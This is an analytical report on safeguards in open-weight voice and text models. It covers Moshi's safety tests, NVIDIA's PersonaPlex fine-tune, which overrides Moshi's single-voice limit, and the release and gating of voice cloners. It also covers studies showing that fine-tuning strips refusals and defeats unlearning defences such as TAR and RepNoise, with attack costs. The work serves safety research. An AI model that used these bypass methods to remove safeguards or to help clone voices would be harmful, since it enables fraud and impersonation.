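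Kyutai also did not release the text-to-speech system its researchers had built to produce training conversations. That system could clone a voice from a short stretch of audio. Kyutai's code documentation lists only three published models (Mimi, Moshiko and Moshika).

### Where Moshi's safeguards come from

Moshi's design lets researchers score its words with benchmarks written for text models, because it predicts the text of its own speech just ahead of the sound. But the design doesn't limit Moshi to one speaker or prevent it from reproducing a recording, since Mimi's tokens can represent any voice, as well as background music.

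Those limits have to come from training, which had five stages:

1. Helium, the underlying text model, learned from 2.1 trillion tokens of English text. The researchers filtered web pages for duplicates, language and resemblance to sources such as Wikipedia.
2. Moshi, starting from Helium, learned from the 7 million hours of audio, with all the speakers in a recording mixed into one stream.
3. Software separated one speaker in each recording from the rest, so that Moshi could learn to handle its own speech and a caller's as two streams.
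4. Moshi then trained on real telephone calls, with their overlaps and interruptions.
5. More than 20,000 hours of synthetic conversation turned it into an assistant. Helium wrote the scripts and the unpublished text-to-speech system spoke them.

In the synthetic conversations used for the last of its five training stages, Moshi always spoke in the same voice, while the other speaker's voice varied at random. In some scripts, the user asked for something unethical or obscene and Moshi refused. Moshi therefore learned both its fixed voice and its refusals in this last stage, which took 30,000 training steps after more than 1.1 million steps on audio. Anyone with the weights can train the model further with a different aim.

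### Toxic text

Défossez and colleagues measured toxic content with ALERT, a safety benchmark for text models. It has 32 categories in six groups (hate, self-harm, weapons, crime, sex and drugs) and scores each out of 100. Higher scores mean safer answers. The table compares Moshi with OpenAI's closed model GPT-4 and the open-weight model Mistral.

| ALERT category | Moshi | GPT-4 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
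| Overall | 83.05 | 99.18 | 75.45 |
| Biological weapons | 98.12 | 100 | 85.91 |
| Suicide | 83.24 | 100 | 61.49 |
| Hate, religion | 82.73 | 100 | 97.06 |
| Cybercrime | 73.68 | 100 | 55.79 |
| Cannabis | 62.95 | 82.07 | 32.66 |

Moshi came eighth out of 11 models, a little lower than Défossez and colleagues suggest when they place it in the middle of the ranking. It scored higher than Mistral overall and did much better on crime, suicide and drugs, but Mistral scored higher in six of the eight hate categories.

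Moshi generated toxic text in the researchers' tests, although they credit it in their conclusion with "satisfying levels of safety by not generating toxic content". Its overall score and 23 of its 32 category scores were below 90, a range labeled "highly unsafe" in the key to the detailed results. That label may be harsh for some categories, since even GPT-4 scored only 82 on cannabis. The results support the weaker claim that Moshi's text was safer overall than that of three other models.

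Open release does not explain the low score, since the best result, 99.98, came from Meta's Llama 2, whose weights are also public. Défossez and colleagues attribute the industry models' higher scores to private annotation, feedback from use, and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Kyutai had far fewer people to do this work.

Moshi's good score on biological weapons may reflect a lack of knowledge as much as caution. Kyutai said it had deliberately limited what the model knows, and a model that knows little can give a harmless answer without detecting that a question is dangerous. The suicide score is more worrying because Kyutai had presented Moshi as a possible companion.

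On this benchmark, Défossez and colleagues also scored only the text Moshi produced, not its voice, though they acknowledge that irony and tone carry meaning of their own. Kyutai trained Moshi to speak in more than 70 styles, including angry, sarcastic and whispering ones. "I'm sure you'll be fine" can be comforting in one style and cruel in another, and a text score doesn't capture the difference. It also can't show whether Moshi responds properly to distress in a caller's voice when the words are neutral.

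### Repeating recordings from training

Generative models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data. Text models reproduce words, but a speech model can also copy a person's pitch and tone, or a melody in the background. Défossez and colleagues therefore treat this copying as an issue of both copyright and consent.

The researchers chose the segment they thought most likely to be copied, which was the most frequent one in the training data that was long enough to test (16 seconds). They generated 100,000 samples from each model and counted exact copies of the segment. Some runs started with no prompt, and others started with the segment's first three seconds. The researchers also varied the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into each prediction. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token. The table shows the results before Moshi learned to handle two streams.

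| Training data | Starting point | Copies at temperature 0 | Copies at temperature 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With duplicates | Nothing | 0% | 0.19% |
| With duplicates | First three seconds | 100% | 98.4% |
| Duplicates removed | Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Duplicates removed | First three seconds | 0% | 0% |

At a rate of 0.19%, 100,000 attempts would produce about 190 copies of one recording. Anyone who had the opening of the segment could get the rest almost every time.

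To remove duplicates, the researchers adapted a technique from music search. Their program turned each recording into a map of its sound energy over time and pitch, and kept only the peaks. It combined each peak with one before and one after to make a signature, which could take about 67 million values. Recordings that share enough signatures in the same order contain the same audio. The program collected the signatures of segments that recurred often, typically at least ten times, and the researchers excluded matching audio from training.

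This safeguard suits open release better than a refusal does, because users can fine-tune away a refusal but cannot recover a recording that the model never learned. If a developer only trains a model not to repeat something, the memory may still be in the weights. Défossez and colleagues found that the version of Moshi they had fine-tuned for conversation did not copy the segment either, but they warn that further fine-tuning could override this.

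The result for that version is also weaker than it looks, because it rests on only 1,000 generations. A model that still made copies at the old rate of 0.19% would produce none in 1,000 attempts about 15% of the time. The evidence is much stronger for the runs that began with the first three seconds, where the old rate was nearly 100%. For the model trained without duplicates, zero copies in 100,000 attempts means the true rate is probably below 0.003%.

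All these figures concern one segment, which was also among the easiest to find and remove. A podcast that appeared three times in the training data would have passed through the filter, and the test did not measure whether Moshi had memorised such material, though models are less likely to memorise what they see rarely. The researchers also counted only exact copies, so the test would have missed a new sentence spoken in the voice of somebody from the training data.

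### Keeping to one voice

A conversational model that hears a caller might start to sound like them. Kyutai says on Moshi's model card, which accompanies the weights, that it trained Moshi to produce only one voice "to avoid impersonation". To check this, its researchers generated 100 hours of conversation between Moshi and a second synthetic speaker. They used a speaker-recognition model to compute an embedding for each segment of Moshi's speech, then compared it with the embeddings of Moshi's first segment and the other speaker's first segment. They left out segments from the first 15 seconds to avoid comparing a reference with itself.

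Moshi's speech was closer to its own reference in 10,249 segments (98.7%) and closer to the other speaker's in 133 (1.3%). The researchers also checked whether the voice drifted during a conversation. It was closer to Moshi's own reference in 98.4% of segments starting 20 to 25 seconds in and 99.3% of those starting at 40 to 45 seconds. The researchers concluded that consistent training data was enough to keep the voice steady, without further control while the model runs.

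This is good evidence that Moshi rarely slips into another voice by accident. The 133 exceptions, about one for every 45 minutes of conversation, may not all be imitations, since the test only shows which of two references a segment resembled more. The test can also miss failures, because a segment in a third person's voice would pass if it were closer to Moshi's reference than to the other speaker's. A conversation that began in the wrong voice and stayed there would also pass, because Moshi's reference is its own first segment.

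The synthetic speakers also differed from real callers, who use bad lines, talk for longer than 45 seconds and sometimes try to make a system misbehave. Kyutai added noise, echo and volume changes to the callers' audio during training, which should help with bad lines. But a test on ordinary synthetic conversations provides little evidence of whether the voice would stay the same when callers deliberately try to change it.

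All three tests also measured Moshi only as Kyutai had trained it, which is a more serious gap for an open-weight model. A company hosting the model could rely on such results as long as it ran the same version. Once the weights are public, the results apply only to unmodified copies. Kyutai made modification easier by publishing separate code for fine-tuning Moshi, which its documentation recommends for adapting the model. The code is useful to honest developers, and withholding it would be odd for a laboratory devoted to open research.

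### What developers built on Moshi

According to its list of publications, Kyutai announced MoshiVis, a version of Moshi that can talk about images, in March 2025. The most revealing derivative for the safety debate is PersonaPlex, which the chip company NVIDIA released on 15 January 2026. Like Moshi, it is a full-duplex model, but users can choose its voice and role.

PersonaPlex reuses Moshi's weights as well as its design. Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2026) state in *PersonaPlex* that they initialised their network with Moshi's weights and then fine-tuned it. NVIDIA's download page for the model, *personaplex-7b-v1*, lists Moshiko, the male-voiced version of Moshi, as the base.

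The method leaves the architecture unchanged. Before a conversation begins, the software puts a short sample of the desired voice into the model's audio stream and a description of the role into its text stream, while a steady tone fills the caller's stream. The model then speaks in the sampled voice. A test like Kyutai's, which compares a speaker's voice with that speaker's own first segment, could rate PersonaPlex as highly consistent no matter whose voice it used.

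Roy and colleagues taught Moshi this using 2,250 hours of synthetic conversation, about one three-thousandth of the audio in Kyutai's main collection. Training took six hours on eight A100 graphics processors, or 48 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour, that is about $100, excluding the cost of making the data, the failed attempts and the researchers' salaries.

The researchers measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the voice sample and the generated speech. Moshi scored 0.10, as expected of a model that ignores the sample and uses its own voice. PersonaPlex scored 0.57, and still reached 0.54 with only a quarter of the training data. The researchers did not test whether a relative or a bank's voice check would accept the imitation, but their results do show that somebody with modest resources could overcome Kyutai's protection against impersonation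 and give the model a different voice.

*NVIDIA PersonaPlex*, the paper in which Roy, Raiman and colleagues introduce NVIDIA's model, criticizes Moshi for locking users into a single voice and role. Kyutai had described this limit as a precaution. NVIDIA saw it as a missing feature and was not trying to defeat a safeguard, which is understandable for a company that wants to build telephone agents for different businesses.

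The other improvements in PersonaPlex support the case for openness, because NVIDIA made them by building on another laboratory's work. Moshi often mistook a pause for the end of a turn. In one test with synthetic speech, it started talking in 98.5% of the pauses, compared with 35.8% for the published version of PersonaPlex. In customer-service tests, where GPT-4o graded how well each model kept to its role and instructions, the average rose from 1.75 for Moshi to 4.48 for PersonaPlex. But a fraudster posing as an insurance company could also use a prompt that gives a model a name, an employer and a customer's details to verify.

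How much PersonaPlex adds to the danger depends on what was already available. Roy and colleagues made their training conversations with Dia and Chatterbox, two existing text-to-speech models that can clone a voice from a sample. Fraudsters could therefore already make a cloned voice read a prepared text, or hold a conversation by chaining such a model with others. PersonaPlex adds speed and more natural turn-taking. In one test, the published version stopped talking an average of 0.24 seconds after a caller interrupted. NVIDIA could probably have built such a system without Moshi. Its later conversational voice model, Nemotron 3 VoiceChat, is not built on Moshi, according to NVIDIA's *Which speech AI models have been validated for deployment*. Moshi's release probably made more difference to smaller developers, who have fewer alternatives.

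For the published version, NVIDIA replaced the real people's voices in its synthetic conversations with artificial ones, citing privacy. It also added 1,217 hours of real telephone calls to the training data. The similarity score rose to 0.65. Preventing voice imitation is thus a separate problem from protecting the people in the training data, and replacing their voices did nothing to solve it.

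NVIDIA gates the download and collects users' contact details. It also asks developers to make sure the model suits their purpose and to address unforeseen misuse. Roy and colleagues tested naturalness, voice similarity, timing and how well the model kept to its role, and left further alignment training for future work. They did not measure whether the fine-tuned model still refused the requests that Moshi refuses.

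By June 2026, PersonaPlex's page showed 346,041 downloads in the previous month and listed 37 models fine-tuned from it. Two months earlier, the counters in Kyutai's *Moshi v0.1 Release* showed about 148,000 downloads for Moshiko and 6,000 for Moshika. These counts include automated and repeated downloads, so the number of users is certainly lower.

The counts also do not measure how many people misuse the models. Kyutai wrote its technical report and model card at the time of release, before there was any misuse to record. Evidence of misuse would have to come from victims, police or researchers, who would also need to work out which model had produced a recording. Kyutai tried to watermark Moshi's speech, but its attempts did not produce a reliable way to identify the model.

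## Holding back, gating and withdrawing voice cloning

When Kyutai released Moshi, it withheld the text-to-speech system that had voiced the model's training conversations. That system could clone a voice from a short recording. In July 2025 Kyutai published an improved version without the part that clones new voices. It later tried other arrangements, and Microsoft and OpenAI chose different ones for similar models. The experience of these three developers allows a rough comparison of ways to keep some control over a voice cloner.

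### A synthesiser without its encoder

Kyutai TTS 1.6B reads English and French aloud in a voice copied from a ten-second sample, including the speaker's intonation and mannerisms and the quality of the recording. Kyutai released the weights under CC-BY 4.0, the same permissive licence as Moshi's, but withheld the cloning function. In its July announcement, Kyutai said this was "to prevent abuse", and on the project page it said it wanted to make sure people cloned voices only with consent.

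The restriction works because the encoder that computes speaker embeddings is separate from the synthesiser. The synthesiser receives an embedding through cross-attention, which lets a network draw on a second input at every step of its calculation. According to the model card, Kyutai published the synthesiser with finished embeddings for a fixed set of voices. Users can pick any of these voices, but they cannot turn a recording of a neighbour into a suitable embedding. An unrelated encoder would not help, because each encoder arranges the numbers in its embeddings differently and the synthesiser learned to use only one arrangement.

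This is harder to get around than a trained refusal, since the user has to rebuild a missing component. But it limits only what comes with the download. Kyutai kept adding donated voices to the set for months after it released the weights, so the published synthesiser can clearly speak in voices that did not come with it.

Nobody appears to have published a way to restore the cloning function. That is weak evidence that nobody has done it, because a fraudster would have no reason to announce it. People who wanted a voice cloner could also soon get one from Kyutai.

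The fixed set of voices also has consent problems. Kyutai took most of them from research datasets and from volunteers, who submitted 374 recordings, 228 of which passed verification. But the set also includes Charles de Gaulle's voice, taken from a recording of his 1940 radio appeal that Kyutai assumes is in the public domain. That would settle the copyright in the recording, but de Gaulle died in 1970 and never agreed to have his voice cloned.

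The volunteers did agree, but they may find it hard to change their minds. Kyutai published their recordings under CC0, which gives up practically all rights in them. In the project's *Terms of Use*, Kyutai warned volunteers that it could not control how others used the data. In its *Privacy Policy*, Kyutai promises to delete a voice on request from the datasets it released, but it can't promise the same for copies that other people have made.

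By September 2025, Kyutai had also published TTS 0.75B, a smaller English model that clones voices and has no gate. On the model card, Kyutai reported a speaker similarity of 74.9%, against 80.9% for the 1.6B model. It argued that the smaller model seemed safe to release because it was in line with existing models such as CSM.

This is an argument from marginal risk, and it could also have justified releasing the cloning function of Kyutai's larger 1.6B model, at least for English. In a separate test on 15 English news articles, Kyutai measured a similarity of 82.5% for CSM and 77.1% for the 1.6B model. Kyutai could reply that similarity depends on the test, since the two tests gave different scores for the same model, and that the 1.6B model made about half as many errors in the words as CSM did. But a developer that sets its safety limit by comparison with rivals can reach opposite decisions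 depending on which test it uses.

### A login page for Pocket TTS

In January 2026, Kyutai released Pocket TTS, a 100-million-parameter model that runs on an ordinary laptop processor. This time it included voice cloning, at first only in English. In April, Kyutai added five more languages.

Kyutai offers Pocket TTS in two versions. The version without voice cloning is open to anyone and comes with preset voices. According to *phoonnx pocket tts*, a converted copy of the model, Pocket TTS stores a voice as a state rather than an embedding. The state is the set of numbers held inside the network after it has processed a speaker's audio. Kyutai supplies states for the preset voices, and the full version can also compute and save a new state from any recording.

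To download the full version, users must log in to Hugging Face, agree to share contact details and accept a list of prohibited uses. These include cloning a voice without the speaker's explicit and lawful consent, making fraudulent calls, and presenting generated speech as a genuine recording. Kyutai disclaims all liability for uses that break these rules.

The procedure does not require evidence that any speaker has consented. The user accepts the conditions once, before choosing a voice, and then runs the model on a computer that Kyutai cannot monitor. Honest users learn the rules and Kyutai gets a record of who downloaded the model, but a fraudster can get access in a few minutes with an email address. The separate version without cloning may do more good, because people who only want a program to read articles aloud have no reason to obtain the cloning weights.

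Download figures give some idea of how people responded. Hugging Face's counters cover roughly the previous month. The table combines counts from Kyutai's model card for the 0.75B model in January, Kyutai's list of speech models in April, and individual model pages in June.

| Model | Clones a new voice | Requires login | 8 January 2026 | 16 April 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyutai TTS 0.75B | Yes | No | 185,262 | 100,000 | – |
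| Kyutai TTS 1.6B | No | No | – | 56,200 | 150,981 (24 June) |
| Pocket TTS | Yes | Yes | – | 32,600 | – |
| Pocket TTS without cloning | No | No | – | 35,800 | – |
| An ungated copy of Pocket TTS | Yes | No | – | – | 6 (20 June) |

In April, people downloaded the gated version of Pocket TTS almost as often as the open one, so many people got the cloning function despite the login. The most popular of Kyutai's four models clones voices without any gate, but this doesn't show that the gate reduced Pocket TTS's users by two-thirds. Kyutai provides the 0.75B model mainly for scientific comparisons, which may account for many automated downloads. Download counts can also change greatly without any change in the gate. The count for the 1.6B model nearly tripled in ten weeks.

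### A licence that works against the gate

By June 2026, other users had posted copies of the cloning weights that required no login. The software project OpenEnsemble offered a mirror of Kyutai's English version so that its users could install Pocket TTS without going through the gate. It cited the CC-BY 4.0 licence as justification.

The licence does seem to allow this. CC-BY 4.0 permits any use and lets anyone who receives a work pass it on, as long as they credit the author. Suppose Anna logs in, accepts Kyutai's conditions and downloads the model. The licence permits her to post the weights on her own page with a credit to Kyutai. Ben then downloads them from her page without logging in or accepting anything. He still has permission to use the model, because the licence automatically extends to every later recipient. Kyutai can argue that it has an agreement with Anna about how she will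 use the model, but it would be much harder to argue that it has one with Ben.

Fraud is illegal whether or not Ben has accepted any terms. The gap therefore matters most for uses that break Kyutai's rules but may not break the law, such as cloning a friend's voice as a joke in a country where people have few rights over their voices. It also matters for enforcement, because a developer that has permitted redistribution has little basis for asking Hugging Face to remove a mirror.

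Most of the copies do not look like attempts to help fraudsters. OpenEnsemble repeats the rule against cloning without consent, as does the user who posted the second ungated copy of Kyutai's model, which had six downloads. Others converted the weights to run in different software. Ignitive Labs made its conversion, *Pocket TTS ONNX (English)*, to give voices to game characters. The company described the original as gated, offered its own version to anyone, and asked for "documented" consent, which is stricter than Kyutai's wording. A conversion posted in August 2026, *pocket tts GGUF*, includes the speaker encoder for several languages. *mlx pocket tts* followed in September, with a request to clone voices only with the speaker's explicit authorisation. Most of these copies therefore repeat the rules but do not require users to accept them.

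Kyutai has encouraged much of this activity. In the June 2026 documentation, it lists more than a dozen outside projects that use or adapt Pocket TTS. Some are accessibility tools, including a screen reader, the sort of benefit that supporters of open release hope for. The list also includes a server advertised as able to clone any voice from 20 seconds of audio, and a modification for the game *Hogwarts Legacy* that lets players talk to its characters in their original voices. Kyutai does not mention whether the actors agreed. It is hard to promote such tools widely while limiting voice cloning to people who have accepted a list of rules.

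A developer that wants its restrictions to apply to every copy of a model has to write them into the licence and require anyone who redistributes the model to pass them on, as the licence of the language model BLOOM does. Alternatively, a developer can forbid redistribution, which would give it grounds to demand that a host take down mirrors. Either choice would move the model further from the Open Source Initiative's definition, and neither would stop someone already willing to commit fraud.

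### Microsoft withdraws VibeVoice

Microsoft tried to take back control of its text-to-speech model VibeVoice after publishing it. The company released the model on 25 August 2025, according to the timeline on the project's code page, *VibeVoice* (2025). VibeVoice can generate up to 90 minutes of speech with as many as four speakers, and it can clone their voices from audio samples. Microsoft published a version with 1.5 billion parameters, followed by a 7-billion-parameter version a day later.

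PYMNTS's *Microsoft Unveils VibeVoice for Longer Conversational AI Audio* reported that the release's safeguards included a spoken disclaimer in the generated audio, a hidden watermark, and rules against impersonation, disinformation and live deepfakes. The model card for VibeVoice's larger version also mentions logging users' requests to detect patterns of abuse. Logging can work on a hosted demo, but not on downloaded copies.

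The rules also had a weak legal basis. Microsoft used the MIT licence, which allows people to use, change and redistribute software for almost any purpose if they keep the copyright notice. In the model card, Microsoft says the release is not licensed for cloning a real person's voice without recorded consent, but a user who read only the licence would conclude that it is.

Microsoft took the project down within 11 days of the release. In its notice of 5 September, Microsoft (2025) said it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and had disabled the project's page until it was confident that such use was no longer possible. It did not explain what people had done, how many cases it had found or whether anyone had been harmed, so the notice is evidence that some unwanted use occurred quickly, but not that it was serious or common.

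Microsoft could not meet the condition it had set itself. An outside developer group, vibevoice-community (2025), made a backup on 4 September, the day before the notice, citing the MIT licence. The group has since added its own fine-tuning code, which lets users adapt VibeVoice to a new language or a particular voice. This made the model easier to modify than it was before Microsoft withdrew it. In August 2026, a non-Microsoft account was still offering the 7-billion-parameter version, with instructions for cloning.

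By May 2026, Microsoft's notice stated only that the company had removed the text-to-speech code. It no longer included the promise to wait until misuse was impossible. Microsoft had disabled its online demo of the 1.5-billion-parameter model but linked to that model's weights from the same page. The withdrawal applied more to the code and the demo than to the weights, which are the expensive part to replace.

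For its next speech model, VibeVoice-Realtime, Microsoft moved closer to Kyutai's approach to TTS 1.6B. It released the half-billion-parameter model in December 2025 and supplied the voices only as precomputed data, partly to reduce the risk of deepfakes. It told users who wanted a custom voice to contact its team, and two weeks later it added experimental voices in nine languages. The community group, which otherwise tries to keep every function available, reported that Microsoft had removed the cloning components and that the group's own version of the model did not support cloning either. Leaving cloning out at the start has apparently restricted it more effectively than Microsoft's earlier attempt to withdraw it after release, though the evidence comes from only one model.

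### Voice Engine stays with OpenAI

OpenAI developed its voice cloner, Voice Engine, in late 2022 and never published the weights. The model can read a text in a new speaker's voice from a 15-second sample, without additional training. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) says that the company had used the model for ChatGPT's voices since September 2023. In November 2023 it offered developers six preset voices made from recordings by professional actors. The public could therefore use the synthesiser for years but could not give it a new voice.

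OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (March 2024) described a trial of voice cloning with a small group of partners. The partners had to obtain the speaker's informed consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and they could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored how partners used the model. It decided against a wide release and recommended that banks stop accepting a voice as proof of identity.

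The trial also shows that keeping a cloner closed can deny people its benefits. Doctors at a Rhode Island hospital group used Voice Engine to recreate the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumour, using audio from a video made for a school project. A similar patient elsewhere could have used it only if a partner offered access. A hospital could run an open-weight cloner on its own computers.

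OpenAI widened access slowly. BGR reported that more than a year after the preview, only a short list of partners could use Voice Engine. When OpenAI released new voice models in March 2025, developers could still choose only preset voices, and The Decoder noted that GPT-4o, which generates audio directly, seemed to have replaced Voice Engine. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to a service called Custom Voices, but only for eligible customers.

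OpenAI still restricts voice cloning, according to its current documentation. Any paying developer can create a voice from a written description, but copying a real voice requires approval and a matching recording of the speaker's consent. Each organisation can create at most 20 voices from recordings. A voice also stops working if someone deletes or revokes it, whereas no developer can disable a cloned voice stored on someone else's computer.

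Voice Engine is thus the only one of these cloners that its developer has kept under control throughout. By July 2025, when Kyutai compared its model with its rivals, several developers besides OpenAI had systems that could imitate a speaker from a sample, so OpenAI's restraint had not kept voice cloning rare.

### Who controls what

The measures apply to different things, and a measure that works in one respect may do nothing in another.

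| Measure | Examples | What the developer controls | What escapes its control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the encoder | Kyutai TTS 1.6B, VibeVoice-Realtime | What the official copy can do | Any replacement that outsiders build |
| Gated download | Pocket TTS | Who gets the official copy | Mirrors, and all use after the download |
| List of prohibited uses | Pocket TTS, VibeVoice | What users may lawfully do, as far as the terms bind them | Users who ignore the terms or never accepted them |
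| Withdrawal | VibeVoice | Whether the developer goes on supplying copies | Every existing copy |
| Hosted service | Voice Engine, Custom Voices | Who uses the model, for which voices and on what terms | Other developers' models |

Leaving out the encoder is the only measure in the table that limits what an open-weight model can do for someone who intends to break the rules. It also restricts honest users the most, since a person who is about to lose their own voice cannot clone it either. Gating access restricts honest users much less, but it also prevents much less misuse.

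None of these cases shows how much fraud a measure prevented. Kyutai's 32,600 downloads include only people who got through the gate, which could have turned away nine out of ten would-be fraudsters or none. Hugging Face could in principle count visitors who leave the page without accepting the conditions, but that count would also include people who lost interest or did not want to share their contact details. Some of the fraudsters counted would also have gone to a mirror or another model.

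Comparing the developers does not solve this problem. Microsoft reported misuse of VibeVoice, while Kyutai has published no such report about Pocket TTS, but the difference might be due to the gate, the models' quality, or how hard each developer looked for misuse. The cases are better evidence about copying, which leaves public traces. Outsiders copied both models, and the permissive licences gave them reason to think they were allowed to, but the cases do not show whether the copies led to additional victims.

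## Experiments on whether safeguards last in open-weight models

Pocket TTS and VibeVoice show how quickly people copy published weights, but not how hard it is to remove a built-in safeguard. To test that, researchers tamper with a copy of a safeguarded model as an outsider might, then measure how harmful its answers have become and how capable it still is. They need both measurements because a model that agrees to everything but talks nonsense is of little use to an attacker. They usually measure the attacker's effort in steps, each of which is one update of the weights from a small batch of examples. The experiments described here all used text models, so any conclusions about voice models are inferences.

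### Refusals

Trained refusals are easy to remove. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, cite earlier work in which a few steps of fine-tuning removed them. According to CBS News, Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a search term for versions that no longer refuse requests, though many may be variants of the same few models.

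*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far. It tested 21 open-weight models, with up to about 8 billion parameters, against nine kinds of tampering. For each combination of model and tampering method, the researchers tried 40 sets of training settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means full and convincing help with harmful requests, every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. Smaller experiments on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results, so size alone did not protect the models.

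Fine-tuning on harmless data also made the models more willing to help with harmful requests, though less than deliberate attacks did. A company that adapts a model to its own business can therefore weaken the model's refusals without meaning to or noticing.

### Unlearning and training against tampering

Unlearning goes further than refusal by training a finished model to lose particular knowledge, so that it cannot provide that knowledge even if it complies with a request. One method, RepNoise, pushes the model's internal representation of harmful text towards random noise. In a test by RepNoise's developers, a 7-billion-parameter model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

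In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates attacks while training the model and adjusts the weights until the attacks have little effect. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, combined this with unlearning in a method called TAR. They reported that it withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning in tests with 28 different attacks, and described it as the first method to survive such rigorous testing.

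Qi and colleagues repeated some of these tests on the models that both groups had published. The original RepNoise test always used the training data in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran the attack five times, the worst run at some settings left the model almost as harmful as an undefended model after an attack. For TAR, they used a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, on which guessing scores 25%. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of three attacks failed completely. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, and the highest score for all three was above 60%, close to the model's score before unlearning.

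An average over several runs would hide this weakness, because an attacker who has a copy of the model can try as often as they like and keep the best result. If an attack works one time in five, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A durability test should therefore report the worst outcome for the defender over many attempts.

TAR also damaged the model it protected. The table shows scores for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model before and after the developers applied the revised version of TAR. In the last row, a lower score is better.

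| Test | Before TAR | After TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 32.2 |

The model had less knowledge about weapons but had become more likely to answer other harmful requests, perhaps because the new training overwrote some of its refusals. The developers had revised TAR because the first version's data had a fault. That version scored no better than chance in the standard test, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in the usual chat format. The revision closed this gap but also made the model give garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

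Qi and colleagues don't conclude that such defences are worthless, but they want developers to make claims as narrow as those from makers of safes, who may certify that a safe resists an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A claim about a model would specify the kinds of tampering, the number of steps and the range of settings tested. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that even a thorough fine-tuning test is incomplete, because someone running a model on their own computer can manipulate its internal state without changing the weights. *TamperTest* tracks safety throughout fine-tuning, because measurements taken only before and after an attack miss what happens in between.

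The results of 2026 are mostly discouraging. Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven defences, applied each to three models and found none that resisted the full set of attacks while preserving ordinary ability. Four of the seven made almost no difference to the two models that had already undergone post-training. In a separate test, the TAR model that its developers had published for refusals reduced the worst harmfulness score from 0.88 to 0.76, but its general knowledge score had dropped from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. The defences did better against a much weaker attack of at most 64 steps, with 2% harmful examples in the data. One of them, Booster, cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 after the researchers tuned its settings. That could help against accidental damage, but not against someone who intends harm.

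A newer method, PATCHER, tries to make the rehearsed attacks stronger. Simulating a long attack at every training step would cost too much, so PATCHER runs one long attack, records the total change it makes to the weights, and reuses that change many times. If θ stands for the model's weights and δ for the recorded change, the developer minimises

α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

where L measures how far the model's answers are from safe ones, and α sets how much weight the attacked version gets. The model thus learns to answer safely both as released and after an attack like the one rehearsed.

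*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which introduces PATCHER, reports that the method reduced successful harmful requests by 67.5% compared with the next best method, without loss of usefulness. That figure comes from tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with one set of attack data, where the success rate fell from 56.0% to 18.2%. With another set, it fell only from 76.1% to 71.4%, a reduction of about 6%. Attackers choose their own data, so the smaller reduction is the better guide. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in the same tests, though its developers had designed it mainly to remove knowledge and made only modest claims about its effect on refusals.

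### Filtering the training data

Unlearning tends to fail because it suppresses knowledge that is still in the weights, and further training brings it back. Filtering the training data prevents the model from learning the material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text about hazardous biology.

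Their filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms from a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and passed any document with fewer than two of them. This cleared more than 90% of the documents. A small language model, trained on examples that experts had labelled, then classified the rest. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and discarded everything the blocklist had caught, which was about 8% of the main training data.

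The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on papers related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best existing methods. Another method outperformed filtering in only one of the study's tampering attacks, in which the researchers manipulated the models' internal state and tested them with multiple-choice questions. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. Fine-tuning on harmless data did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative method that disrupts how an already trained model processes hazardous text.

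These results deserve more confidence than TAR's because O'Brien and colleagues took care to make their measurements hard to game. They noticed that a model could score 46% on the standard biology test by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. But the models they studied were weak by current standards, and the test covered factual knowledge rather than the ability to make anything. The history of TAR also shows that a study by a method's own developers can't rule out a better attack.

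Running ten thousand steps is also easier than it sounds. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the cost at around $200. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They hope instead that attackers will struggle to get the data. The dataset they used for the attack belongs to a collection of datasets and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would be harder to assemble. If they are right, filtering protects a model for as long as the missing knowledge is scarce.

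Filtering also failed to stop a model from making good use of a passage containing the answer when researchers included one in the prompt. Circuit breaking did prevent this, so the two methods complement each other. However, no combination withstood attacks that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. For biology this may matter little, since a person who already has the passage could read the answer there.

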